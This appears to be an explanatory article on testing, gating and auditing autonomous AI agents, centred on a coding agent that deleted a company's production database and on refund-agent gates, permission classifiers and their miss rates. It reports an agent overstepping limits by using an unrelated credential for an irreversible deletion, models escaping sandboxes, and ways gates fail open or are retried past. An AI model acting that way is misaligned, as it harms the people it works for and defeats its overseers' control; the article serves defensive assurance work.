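# Assurance evidence for bounded autonomous AI systems: testing gates, rollback and replay

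## What bounded autonomy is and what has to be shown about it

A bounded autonomous system is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions itself, within limits that software and people outside the model enforce. Companies use such systems to answer customers, change code and move money. Assurance evidence is anything that gives an outsider good grounds for believing that the limits hold, such as test results, operating logs, recovery drills and records of past decisions. Most of the methods come from older fields, chiefly software testing, financial auditing and safety engineering. They need some adapting because the central component is a language model, and nobody can predict its next action by reading its code.

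The two companies most directly involved in an April 2026 incident each published an account of it, which makes it a useful place to start.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, along with the backups stored alongside it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, the separate copy of a system where developers test changes.

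According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, a string of characters that identifies a program to another company's service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and nobody there knew that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier.

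The agent almost certainly used a Railway token. Crane says so, as does Mahmoud Abdelwahab in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and both reproduce the same request to Railway's servers. Smith (2026), however, wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the credential was a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

The two first-hand accounts disagree about the token's powers. Crane complained that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one project, and that PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind because the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. On this view, "the right scope existed". That seems too generous because, as The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* pointed out, even a project token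 permits any operation within its environment, so a script that only edits domain settings in production could still delete production's volumes. A narrower token could have confined the damage to one environment, but it could not have limited the agent to editing domains.

Three protections might have helped PocketOS: a gate, a working rollback and a usable record. Only the gate was missing outright.

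A gate is a check between a proposed action and its execution, which allows the action, refuses it or sends it for review. On the route the agent took, Railway checked only that the token was genuine. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have become final only after 48 hours. PocketOS had written rules in its project settings and in Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. But the rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands to git, a version-control tool, so it did not literally cover a storage volume. Better wording might have helped, but it would still have been only an instruction, and Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

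The rollback had more mixed results. Crane found that Railway kept volume backups inside the volume they were meant to protect, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything newer. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

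Railway later recovered the data, all of it according to Abdelwahab. The company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the interface. Recovery was therefore possible all along, but nobody at PocketOS could start it, and for over a day nobody at Railway could promise that it would work. For a firm with customers waiting, that was not much better than having no way to recover the data.

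The exact request survived, which establishes what happened but not why. When Crane asked the agent, it listed the principles it had violated, including by guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane presents it as, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the action. Neither account publishes a usable record, which would contain what the agent had read, what it proposed at each step and which versions of the model and rules were running, all captured at the time.

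### Compliance, limits and evidence

The PocketOS agent was autonomous, but it was not bounded with respect to deleting databases. A system can have firm limits on one kind of action and none on another. Much of the confusion about whether an agent is "safe to deploy" comes from failing to distinguish the model's tendency to comply, the limit outside the model, and the evidence that the limit works.

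The tendency to comply is a property of the model. Researchers measure it by running many trials and counting how often the model keeps to its instructions when breaking them would help with the task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model was less prone to break out of its sandbox, an enclosure meant to restrict what an agent can reach. This is an improvement but not a limit, because replacing the model changes the rate, and the next model could break out more often. The rate also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Those scenarios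 were designed to tempt the model, so the result doesn't predict its behavior in ordinary work.

One test of whether something is a limit is whether the action would still fail if the model did everything it could to carry it out. A token without permission to delete volumes passes this test, as does a payment service that rejects refunds above a set amount. A sentence in a system prompt does not pass, however firmly it is worded.

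Limits need evidence because people can be sincerely wrong about which ones they have. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive answered, by Crane's account, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of an AI system's behaviour, and Railway's did not cover this route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the same kind of gap in security tests where Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

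The model's behaviour still matters. Suppose a model proposes a forbidden action once in 1,000 tasks, and the gate wrongly allows one forbidden proposal in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden action happens once in a million tasks, and halving either rate halves the total. But the failures are not independent if the model looks for workarounds, because an agent that meets an obstacle and searches for a way round it will tend to end up where the gate is weak or absent. The PocketOS agent reached Railway's unguarded route by looking for a credential and using the one it found. Multiplying the two rates therefore underestimates the risk from any system whose model looks for workarounds, so the evidence for the gate has to be sufficient without relying on the model's good record.

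### Well designed, or shown to operate

Financial auditors have long assessed two properties of a control, which is any check that prevents or catches errors. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if everybody ran it as written. Operating effectiveness is whether it ran that way throughout the period under audit. The SOC 2 reports that accountants issue on technology suppliers use the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually of several months.

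The PocketOS deletion was a failure of design. Railway's interface ran an operation requested by a program that had identified itself, as its builders intended, so more reliability testing would only have confirmed that it worked as designed. Railway has since changed the design so that deletions through the API also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That may well be right, and the new design is sensible. But the post gives no test results for the delay, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* takes its description of the fix from the same post, so the public has only Railway's word that the delay is in place.

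Auditors also rank the ways of gathering evidence. AS 2201, the American standard for audits of internal control, lists them from weakest to strongest as asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. It adds that asking alone does not provide sufficient evidence. The PocketOS agent's confession would therefore rank lowest, even if it were entirely true.

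The auditor's scheme fits AI agents fairly well, with two complications. First, a clean operating history can mean that a gate works or only that nothing challenged it. If an agent never proposes a forbidden payment in six months, the log contains neither failures nor refusals, and somebody has to submit forbidden proposals on purpose to test the gate. Second, the model behind the agent keeps changing. A new version may propose actions, or combinations of actions, that the old one never tried, which would make months of smooth operation with the old version weaker evidence than they seem.

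### The refund agent and four claims about it

An online shop might let an AI agent handle refund requests. This refund agent has four permitted tools, which let it read an order, issue a refund, message the customer and open a ticket for a human colleague. The shop's software blocks any other tool. The limits on refunds depend on the amount.

| Refund the agent proposes | What happens |
|---|---|
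| Up to $100 | The agent may pay it alone, within a daily total of $5,000 |
| Above $100 and up to $1,000 | A refund needs approval first |
| Above $1,000 | The gate refuses it |

The daily total covers refunds that go out without approval. If the agent has already paid out $4,950 on its own and proposes another $80, the total would reach $5,030, so that refund needs approval even though it is small.

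The agent can stay within all of these limits and still send $80 to a customer who deserved nothing, but the limits give the shop a known worst case. If every refund the agent paid without approval were wrong, the shop could lose up to $5,000 a day, or $150,000 over a 30-day month, plus any wrong refunds that an approver allowed. The shop can decide whether it could accept that loss, but the figure is valid only if the limits hold.

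A reader can find weak points in the design without running the system. Three refunds of $100 on a single order add up to $300, but a rule that checks each refund separately would allow all three, leaving only the daily total to limit repeated refunds. The message tool has no limit on amounts, so the agent could promise a customer in writing a $3,000 refund that it has no power to pay. Even if the system operated perfectly, both cases would leave open what the shop meant its limits to achieve.

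For the shop to rely on the refund agent, four claims have to be true.

1. **The gates refuse forbidden actions.** A $1,200 refund fails, and so does a call to any fifth tool, whatever the model writes and whichever route the request takes. A single forbidden action that goes through is enough to disprove this. No number of refusals quite proves it, which is why the number of trials matters.

2. **Someone other than the agent authorises consequential actions.** For a $250 refund, an approval has to exist before the money moves, and it has to come from somebody who could have said no. Crane asked for much the same after the deletion: a confirmation that "cannot be auto-completed by an agent".

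3. **The shop can recover from failures.** Say the connection drops just after the agent sends an $80 refund to the payment service. The shop must be able to find out whether the customer got the money, and must end up having paid once, not twice or never. Some things are beyond recall, such as a message that the customer has already read, and for those recovery means putting matters right by some further action.

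4. **An investigator can reconstruct every decision.** Months later, somebody who was not there can establish what the agent had read before it proposed the $250 refund, which version of the rules applied, what the gate's verdict was and who approved the payment. The answer comes from stored records and does not depend on asking the model to explain itself.

Each claim needs its own kind of test, and the results are usually combined in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claims also depend on one another, and most of all on the records. To show that approvals worked last quarter, the shop has to list every refund above $100 and find the approval that came before it. That list must come from the payment service, which records every refund it pays, because the gate's own log would omit any refund that bypassed the gate.

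## Allow-lists and fixed rules at the point of action

The easiest gate to test is a deterministic one, a short piece of ordinary code that always returns the same verdict for the same inputs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines such a gate as a function of the requested tool's name, the arguments the agent supplies, and the current state of the database. The gate changes no data and calls no language model, so a persuasive message has no effect on it. The paper's gates return only "allow" or "reject", but the refund agent's gate also needs a "review" verdict.

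Take the earlier example of an $80 refund that the agent proposes after paying out $4,950 that day. The software that runs the agent holds the call back and passes it to the gate, which applies its rules in order:

1. If the tool is not on the allow-list of four permitted tools, refuse.
2. If a refund lacks an order number, a positive amount or a currency, refuse.
3. If the refund is above $1,000, refuse.
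4. If it is above $100, send it for review.
5. If it would take today's unapproved total above $5,000, send it for review.
6. Otherwise, allow the call.

The $80 refund passes the first four rules and stops at rule 5. The software then requests approval instead of calling the payment service, and gives the agent the reason so the agent can tell the customer to expect a delay.

The verdict depends on the inputs being right. The daily total has to come from the shop's own records, not from the agent, which could get it wrong. The payment service also has to receive exactly the call that the gate checked. If another program can change the amount after the verdict, the shop may pay a refund that no gate has checked.

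### Principles from the 1970s

Computer security researchers worked out most of the requirements for such a gate half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to break in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

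Anderson used these requirements to reject Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, worked on the program's behalf. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

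The requirements mean that the refund agent cannot edit the rules or the daily total, that every refund passes through the gate, and that the rules stay few and short. The last requirement is easy to neglect, but each exception the shop adds, such as a higher limit for loyal customers or a different limit in December, multiplies the combinations that somebody has to test.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight design principles, three of which apply directly to agents. Least privilege means giving every program only the powers it needs for its job, a principle the PocketOS token broke. Complete mediation means checking every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. With the daily cap, for example, a total that the gate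 read ten minutes ago may be out of date.

Their principle of fail-safe defaults supports using allow-lists. The system refuses access unless a rule permits it, because people notice mistakes in a list of permissions much sooner than mistakes in a list of prohibitions. If the shop forgets to put the order-reading tool on its allow-list, the agent can't do its job and somebody will soon complain. If the shop listed forbidden tools instead and forgot one that exports customer data, everything would work normally until the agent used that tool.

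### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives similar ideas a formal shape for AI agents. The proposed Runtime Assurance Contract specifies six things:

- what the agent may do alone, with review, or not at all
- which components may carry out which tasks
- how the system moves on after each step, for example by retrying, escalating or stopping
- who reviews, and whether they have the time to do it
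- what every step must record
- which gates are mandatory

Each mandatory gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or ⊥ for "unknown". The system may act only under this condition:

permit = (the policy has selected "act") AND (every applicable gate returns 1)

A check with an unknown result blocks the action, just as a failed check does. For example, if the database does not return the refund agent's daily total, the refund does not go out.

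Zabolotnii contrasts this with a weighted risk score, which adds up several warning signals and refuses only when the sum reaches a threshold. One vendor's published example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, and passes if nothing else about it looks suspicious. Zabolotnii proves that, when signals are yes-or-no and each fires alone in some case, the score and the gates agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With the vendor's weights, the threshold could be at most 0.25, so any single warning would trigger a refusal and the score would no longer weigh the signals against each other.

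The gates performed worse in experiments than the theory suggests. Zabolotnii built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file, half of them containing a violation. With the vendor's settings, the score let through 56 of the 63 violations that called for refusal and all 24 that called for review. The gates let through none of the 63 and 7 of the 24, then none of the 24 after Zabolotnii repaired them using those same cases. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35 of 79 violations. A score tuned in hindsight let through the same 35. Excluding cases that were outside the gates' stated job or that the test setup had mishandled, Zabolotnii counted 16 misses in 62, about a quarter. Several were credentials in places that no gate checked, such as the address a program uses to connect to a database.

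So having the right checks matters more than how a system combines them. Someone who writes both the gates and the tests is likely to overlook the same things in each, so the shop should have somebody else write part of its test set. The formal contract may add little to careful engineering. In a further trial with 24 synthetic episodes, Zabolotnii's system and a separately written one with the same memory and review features both gave the correct verdict on all 72 attempted actions.

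### A test set for the refund agent

Because the gate is deterministic, a tester can write down the required verdict for each case before running it. Most of the useful cases test the boundaries of the rules.

| Proposed call | Unapproved total so far today | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | $0 | Allow |
| Export the customer list | $0 | Refuse |
| Refund $100.00 | $0 | Allow |
| Refund $100.01 | $0 | Review |
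| Refund $1,000.00 | $0 | Review |
| Refund $1,000.01 | $0 | Refuse |
| Refund 90, no currency given | $0 | Refuse |
| Refund −$90 | $0 | Refuse |
| Refund $50.00 | $4,950 | Allow |
| Refund $50.01 | $4,950 | Review |
| Refund $50.00 while the gate is down | $0 | No payment |

The two cases around $100 catch the mistake of coding "up to $100" as "under $100". The missing currency matters because a gate that assumes dollars could approve 90 Kuwaiti dinars, which are worth nearly $300. If the gate accepted a negative refund, the running total could fall and make room for more payments.

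Testing the daily cap requires a sequence of calls. If the agent proposes sixty refunds of $90, the first 55 total $4,950 and may go out. The 56th would bring the total to $5,040, so the gate must block it and the remaining four and send them for approval.

The tester should then repeat the sequence with the refunds arriving at the same moment. After 54 refunds the total is $4,860. If two more arrive together and the gate reads the total for both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $4,950, so the gate approves both and the real total reaches $5,040. This fault does not appear when refunds are submitted one at a time. To prevent it, the gate has to reserve the money as part of approving each refund.

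Tests should also check whether the action ran, since the gate may return "refuse" while other code forwards the payment anyway. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, did this when testing Oathpost, a system of Shaw's own design that checks agents' tool calls at several places. A stand-in for each tool recorded whether the call had run. Shaw also removed the arguments from requests before they reached the part of Oathpost that decides. The verdict stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only comparing the requests themselves exposed the loss. The refund agent could have the same hidden fault. Its gate checks only that an order number is present, so a program that put the wrong order number in every request would change no verdict until the shop introduced a limit per order.

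### Altering the rules to check the tests

A faulty gate can pass its tests if they never exercise the part that is wrong. Mutation testing helps to find such gaps. Testers make one small change to the gate's rules, rerun all the tests and check whether any result differs. If a result differs, the tests have "killed" the altered version, called a mutant. Otherwise, either the tests have a gap or the change does not affect the gate's behaviour.

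Suppose the shop had tested only refunds of $50, $250 and $1,200. Raising the $100 limit to $200 would change none of those verdicts, so the tests would miss both this mutant and a real typing error of the same kind. The $100.01 test catches both. The tests would also miss the deletion of the daily cap unless at least one of them started with money already paid out.

Testers should also check the reason for a refusal. If the only test request above $1,000 also lacks a currency, the gate will refuse it for that reason, and nobody will notice that the $1,000 rule is missing. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by attaching an expected reason for rejection to every mutant.

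Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied mutation testing to access control rules. They created mutants, which are copies of a policy with a deliberate change, such as forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or swapping "permit" and "deny". On one policy with 15 rules, 50 random requests triggered no rules and detected none of 82 mutants, while 15 requests designed around the rules detected 79. On four small policies, random requests triggered every rule but detected only 44% to 52% of the mutants, although some of the undetected mutants may have behaved the same as the original policy.

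Shaw found similar results with Oathpost, which evaluates each request with two separately written programs and gives no decision if they disagree. Shaw made 350 mutants of these programs and the code they share, of which 343 loaded. The two programs disagreed on at least one case for 66% of those, but more than 1,500 test cases failed to detect 25%. Some of the undetected mutants were harmless, so 25% is an upper limit on the faults that the tests missed. In five mutants, both programs shared the altered code and so agreed on the wrong answer, and only an expected result written by a person exposed the fault. Adding 1,360 automatically generated cases raised the number of mutants caught only from 243 to 249. The shop has only six rules, so it can try every plausible single change and write a test for each one that its existing tests miss.

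### Fixed rules on an airline benchmark

All these tests check whether the gate follows its rules. Reddy and colleagues asked whether such gates also help an agent do its job. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark where an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The agent receives a written policy, but the tools do not enforce it. For instance, the cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even when the policy forbids it.

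When the agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. This may be the study's most important number for assurance, because someone who checked the logs only for errors would have missed these failures.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, which blocked ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not yet read.

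| Model | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The result for the small model is fairly solid. The gain was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2), and a replication with new random seeds found almost the same gain. As expected, the gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate fired. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could have been chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the estimated share of tasks it completed on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

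The evidence from gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, is weaker. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate that experiment, and the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. Gates fired in 43 of the 250 runs, which they take as evidence that the stronger model still attempts forbidden changes. It probably does, but the count is unreliable because some of the gates were often wrong.

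All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were right when checked against the benchmark's correct solutions, a precision of 100%. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals, a precision of 5%, and blocked 40 changes that the agent should have made. The passenger gate also scored 100%, but on only nine refusals. In a test of five candidate gates, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A deterministic gate with a badly written rule will make the same mistake every time, so the shop needs to test both that permitted refunds go through and that forbidden ones are blocked.

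Reddy and colleagues also ran two negative controls, on benchmarks where they expected gates to help little. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools themselves reject most forbidden calls. Adding gates there lowered the number of successful runs from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that could be chance, though a bug in one gate had also blocked some corrected retries. On BFCL, which tests how well models call tools, the gate never fired in 200 entries, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. The gates therefore seem to help where a tool accepts whatever it receives, as Railway's did at PocketOS, and to be redundant where the tool already enforces the policy.

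Only one benchmark has a positive result, and the replication repeated the same 50 tasks, so it does not show that the gates would work on new ones. Some of the gain may also have come from the explanation the agent received with each refusal. Reddy and colleagues did not test an agent whose instructions stated the same rules more forcefully, which a fair comparison would include.

### When the gate itself breaks

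The airline gates fail open. If one crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through. This is defensible in a benchmark, where a buggy gate could otherwise block legitimate work and no real passenger loses a booking. With real payments, anything that crashed the gate would also remove the limits.

Shaw found a fault of this kind in Oathpost. The component that checks a coding agent's calls could not handle whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, and it never requested a decision on a call that contained one. If the operator had set it to fail closed, the component refused the call but recorded no decision. By default it failed open, giving no verdict and adding one to a counter of missing evidence. Under that default, an agent could get any call past Oathpost by including one such number. Shaw demonstrated this on the component alone, and the coding agent's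 own permission checks might still have stopped the call.

A single fail-open step can also disable the checks after it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. The check can end in six ways, and five of them allow the action, including an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later safeguards would refuse the action if they received an error, but they never receive one because the check returns an ordinary "allow" instead.

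Failing closed can also cause harm, and Zabolotnii lists delayed medical care, denied service and downtime as examples. A hospital might reasonably prefer an unchecked action to none. The choice is easier for the refund agent, whose gate should fail closed. If it does so for two hours, some customers wait two hours longer for their money, and staff can pay the urgent cases by hand. If it fails open, there is no daily cap, and the shop could lose more than its previous worst case of $5,000 a day. The ticket tool might reasonably fail open, since a ticket does little harm and brings in a human when the automatic route has failed.

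Whichever the shop chooses, the behaviour depends on the code that calls the gate, because a crashed gate cannot refuse anything. The tester therefore has to stop the gate, delay its answer past the time limit and make it return nonsense, checking each time that no money left the payment service's test account.

### What fixed rules cannot do

A fixed rule can check a claim against the shop's records, but it cannot judge intent. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's account. A shop could catch a false purchase date in the same way, but not a false claim that a vase arrived broken, because the database has no record of the vase's condition. Koch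 (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, makes a similar distinction for a purchasing agent. A list of approved suppliers and a €5,000 approval threshold work well as fixed rules, but a duty to rank suppliers fairly needs human judgement.

The gate also cannot correct a wrong policy. If a manager enters a limit of $1,000 when the shop meant $100, the gate will enforce $1,000, and tests based on the same document will pass. Somebody who knows why the limits exist has to read them to catch the error. Mutation testing would not catch it, because it compares the gate with its tests, not with what the shop intended.

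A gate also does not protect a route that avoids it. *guardscope* (2026) presents a method for measuring this gap across 15 paths through which an agent can act. It compares a control's own records with activity observed at the kernel, the core of the operating system, to establish whether the control checked each action, prevented it or missed it. If the refund agent could run code and read a file containing the payment service's key, it could pay refunds without calling its refund tool, much as the PocketOS agent reached Railway directly. The best protection is to keep the key where only the gated software can use it. A tester can then try to pay a refund using everything the agent can access, and confirm that the payment service rejects the attempt.

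Sometimes a call passes through the gate but lacks the information the rule needs. Shaw found that a list of permitted network destinations had no effect behind a gateway that did not report the destination. Oathpost marked the rule "not applicable" and allowed the call. Each rule therefore needs testing everywhere the shop relies on it.

A gate cannot make a required action happen. It checks only actions the agent proposes, so if the shop owes a customer $60 and the agent never proposes the refund, the gate has nothing to check or log. A correct refusal can also leave the work undone. On one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. To catch omissions, the shop has to check customers' requests for any that have led to no payment, refusal or ticket after, say, three days.

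## Thresholds, error rates and the number of trials they need

A model can make an informed guess about whether a vase really arrived broken, which no fixed rule can determine. It might use the customer's message, photographs and order history to produce a risk score, in this case the probability that the refund is undeserved. The gate compares the score with a threshold, the value at which its verdict changes.

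A gate that relies on a guess will sometimes be wrong, however carefully it is built. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful action that the gate lets through, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it misses. A false positive is a harmless action that the gate blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The two rates can't be compared directly because they have different denominators.

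### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose the shop adds a risk score to the refund agent's gate and applies it only to refunds that the fixed rules would allow. A high score can then stop an $80 refund, but the rules still block a $1,200 refund whatever its score.

Let p be the probability that a refund is undeserved, L the loss from paying it, and B the cost of blocking an honest customer. Paying costs p × L on average, and blocking costs (1 − p) × B. The gate should therefore block when

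p > B / (B + L)

If blocking an honest customer costs the shop $20 in staff time and lost goodwill, the threshold for an $80 refund is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. For a $20 refund it is 50%, because the shop loses less by paying a fraudulent claim.

Take 1,000 requests for $80, of which 80 are undeserved. With an invented but plausible spread of scores, three thresholds might give these results:

| Block at a score of | Undeserved refunds paid (of 80) | Honest customers blocked (of 920) | Total cost |
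|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 8 | 128 | $3,200 |
| 20% or more | 18 | 38 | $2,200 |
| 50% or more | 42 | 2 | $3,400 |

Raising the threshold always means fewer false positives but more misses. At the cheapest setting, the shop pays more than twice as many undeserved refunds as at the strictest one, which it may find uncomfortable even though the total cost is lower.

Sending doubtful cases for review costs less. If a colleague can settle a case correctly for $4, the gate should decide only when its expected loss is below that amount. It should therefore pay when the score is below 5%, refuse when it is above 80%, and send the rest for review. In this example, 160 requests go to review and the total cost falls to $1,320. Reviewers make mistakes, so the true saving would be smaller.

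These calculations work only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the requests scoring 40% are undeserved. To check this, the shop has to find out which requests were undeserved, and it may never learn that about refused requests unless staff investigate a random sample of them.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an unusually well-documented gate of this type. In "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not check tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. It also skips edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

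The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them.

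Anthropic published these error rates in 2026:

| What Anthropic measured | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in its employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among real harmful actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier has no numerical threshold, but adding the second stage has the same effect as raising one. False positives fall by a factor of about 20, but the classifier misses more than twice as many real harmful actions.

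The 17% is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's history.

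When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. This makes false positives less disruptive, but it also gives the agent several attempts to get past the classifier. If three attempts each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Similar attempts probably tend to fail together, which would lower that figure, but an agent that learned from the reasons for each block could raise it.

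### The effect of the base rate

Suppose a coding agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. That proportion is invented, but with Anthropic's rates for both stages it gives these results:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 17 | about 99,500 |
| Blocked | 83 | about 400 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or about one in six, are correct. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that wrongly blocking even 0.4% of them produces more false alarms than correct blocks. If one action in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, about two in three of the same gate's blocks would be correct.

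The gate stops 83% of harmful actions, but a manager who learns that five in six of its blocks are mistakes may want to loosen it. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this gate classifies 99.58% of actions correctly, while a gate that allowed every action, including the harmful ones, would score 99.9%.

In the same example, the first stage alone would let through about 7 harmful actions and block about 8,490 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids roughly 780 false positives for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than 780 false positives. If each false positive costs ten cents in computing and delay, a miss must cost less than $78. That may hold for a developer's scratch files but not for a production database, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

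Misses are also hard to measure because harmful actions are rare. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would contain, on average, 0.17 harmful ones. Testers therefore have to collect harmful actions from past incidents or invent them. Past incidents yield small samples, like Anthropic's 52, and invented actions may be unrealistic.

### What the test cases represent

A miss rate is an average over a particular set of harmful actions. A gate that missed 5% of blatant violations and 65% of ambiguous ones would have a miss rate of 17% if one violation in five were ambiguous, and 53% if four in five were.

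*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had. The two results are compatible, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. Which figure is the better guide for a company depends largely on how precisely its staff write requests.

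Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the rate on real traffic, so comparing it with the earlier 17% does not show how much the classifier has improved. In an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

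The definition of "harmful" matters as much as the choice of cases. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They reused the ambiguous tasks from Ji and colleagues, so their study is not fully independent confirmation. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded what the task permitted. Two of the three blocked permitted actions more often than forbidden ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

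But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one case, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the checker hadn't been given that rule. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, miss rates on the same actions fell from 67%–92% to 8%–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Giving the gate better information can therefore reduce both errors at once, which moving a threshold can't do. The size of this gain is a best case, because the added rules were the ones that defined the right answers.

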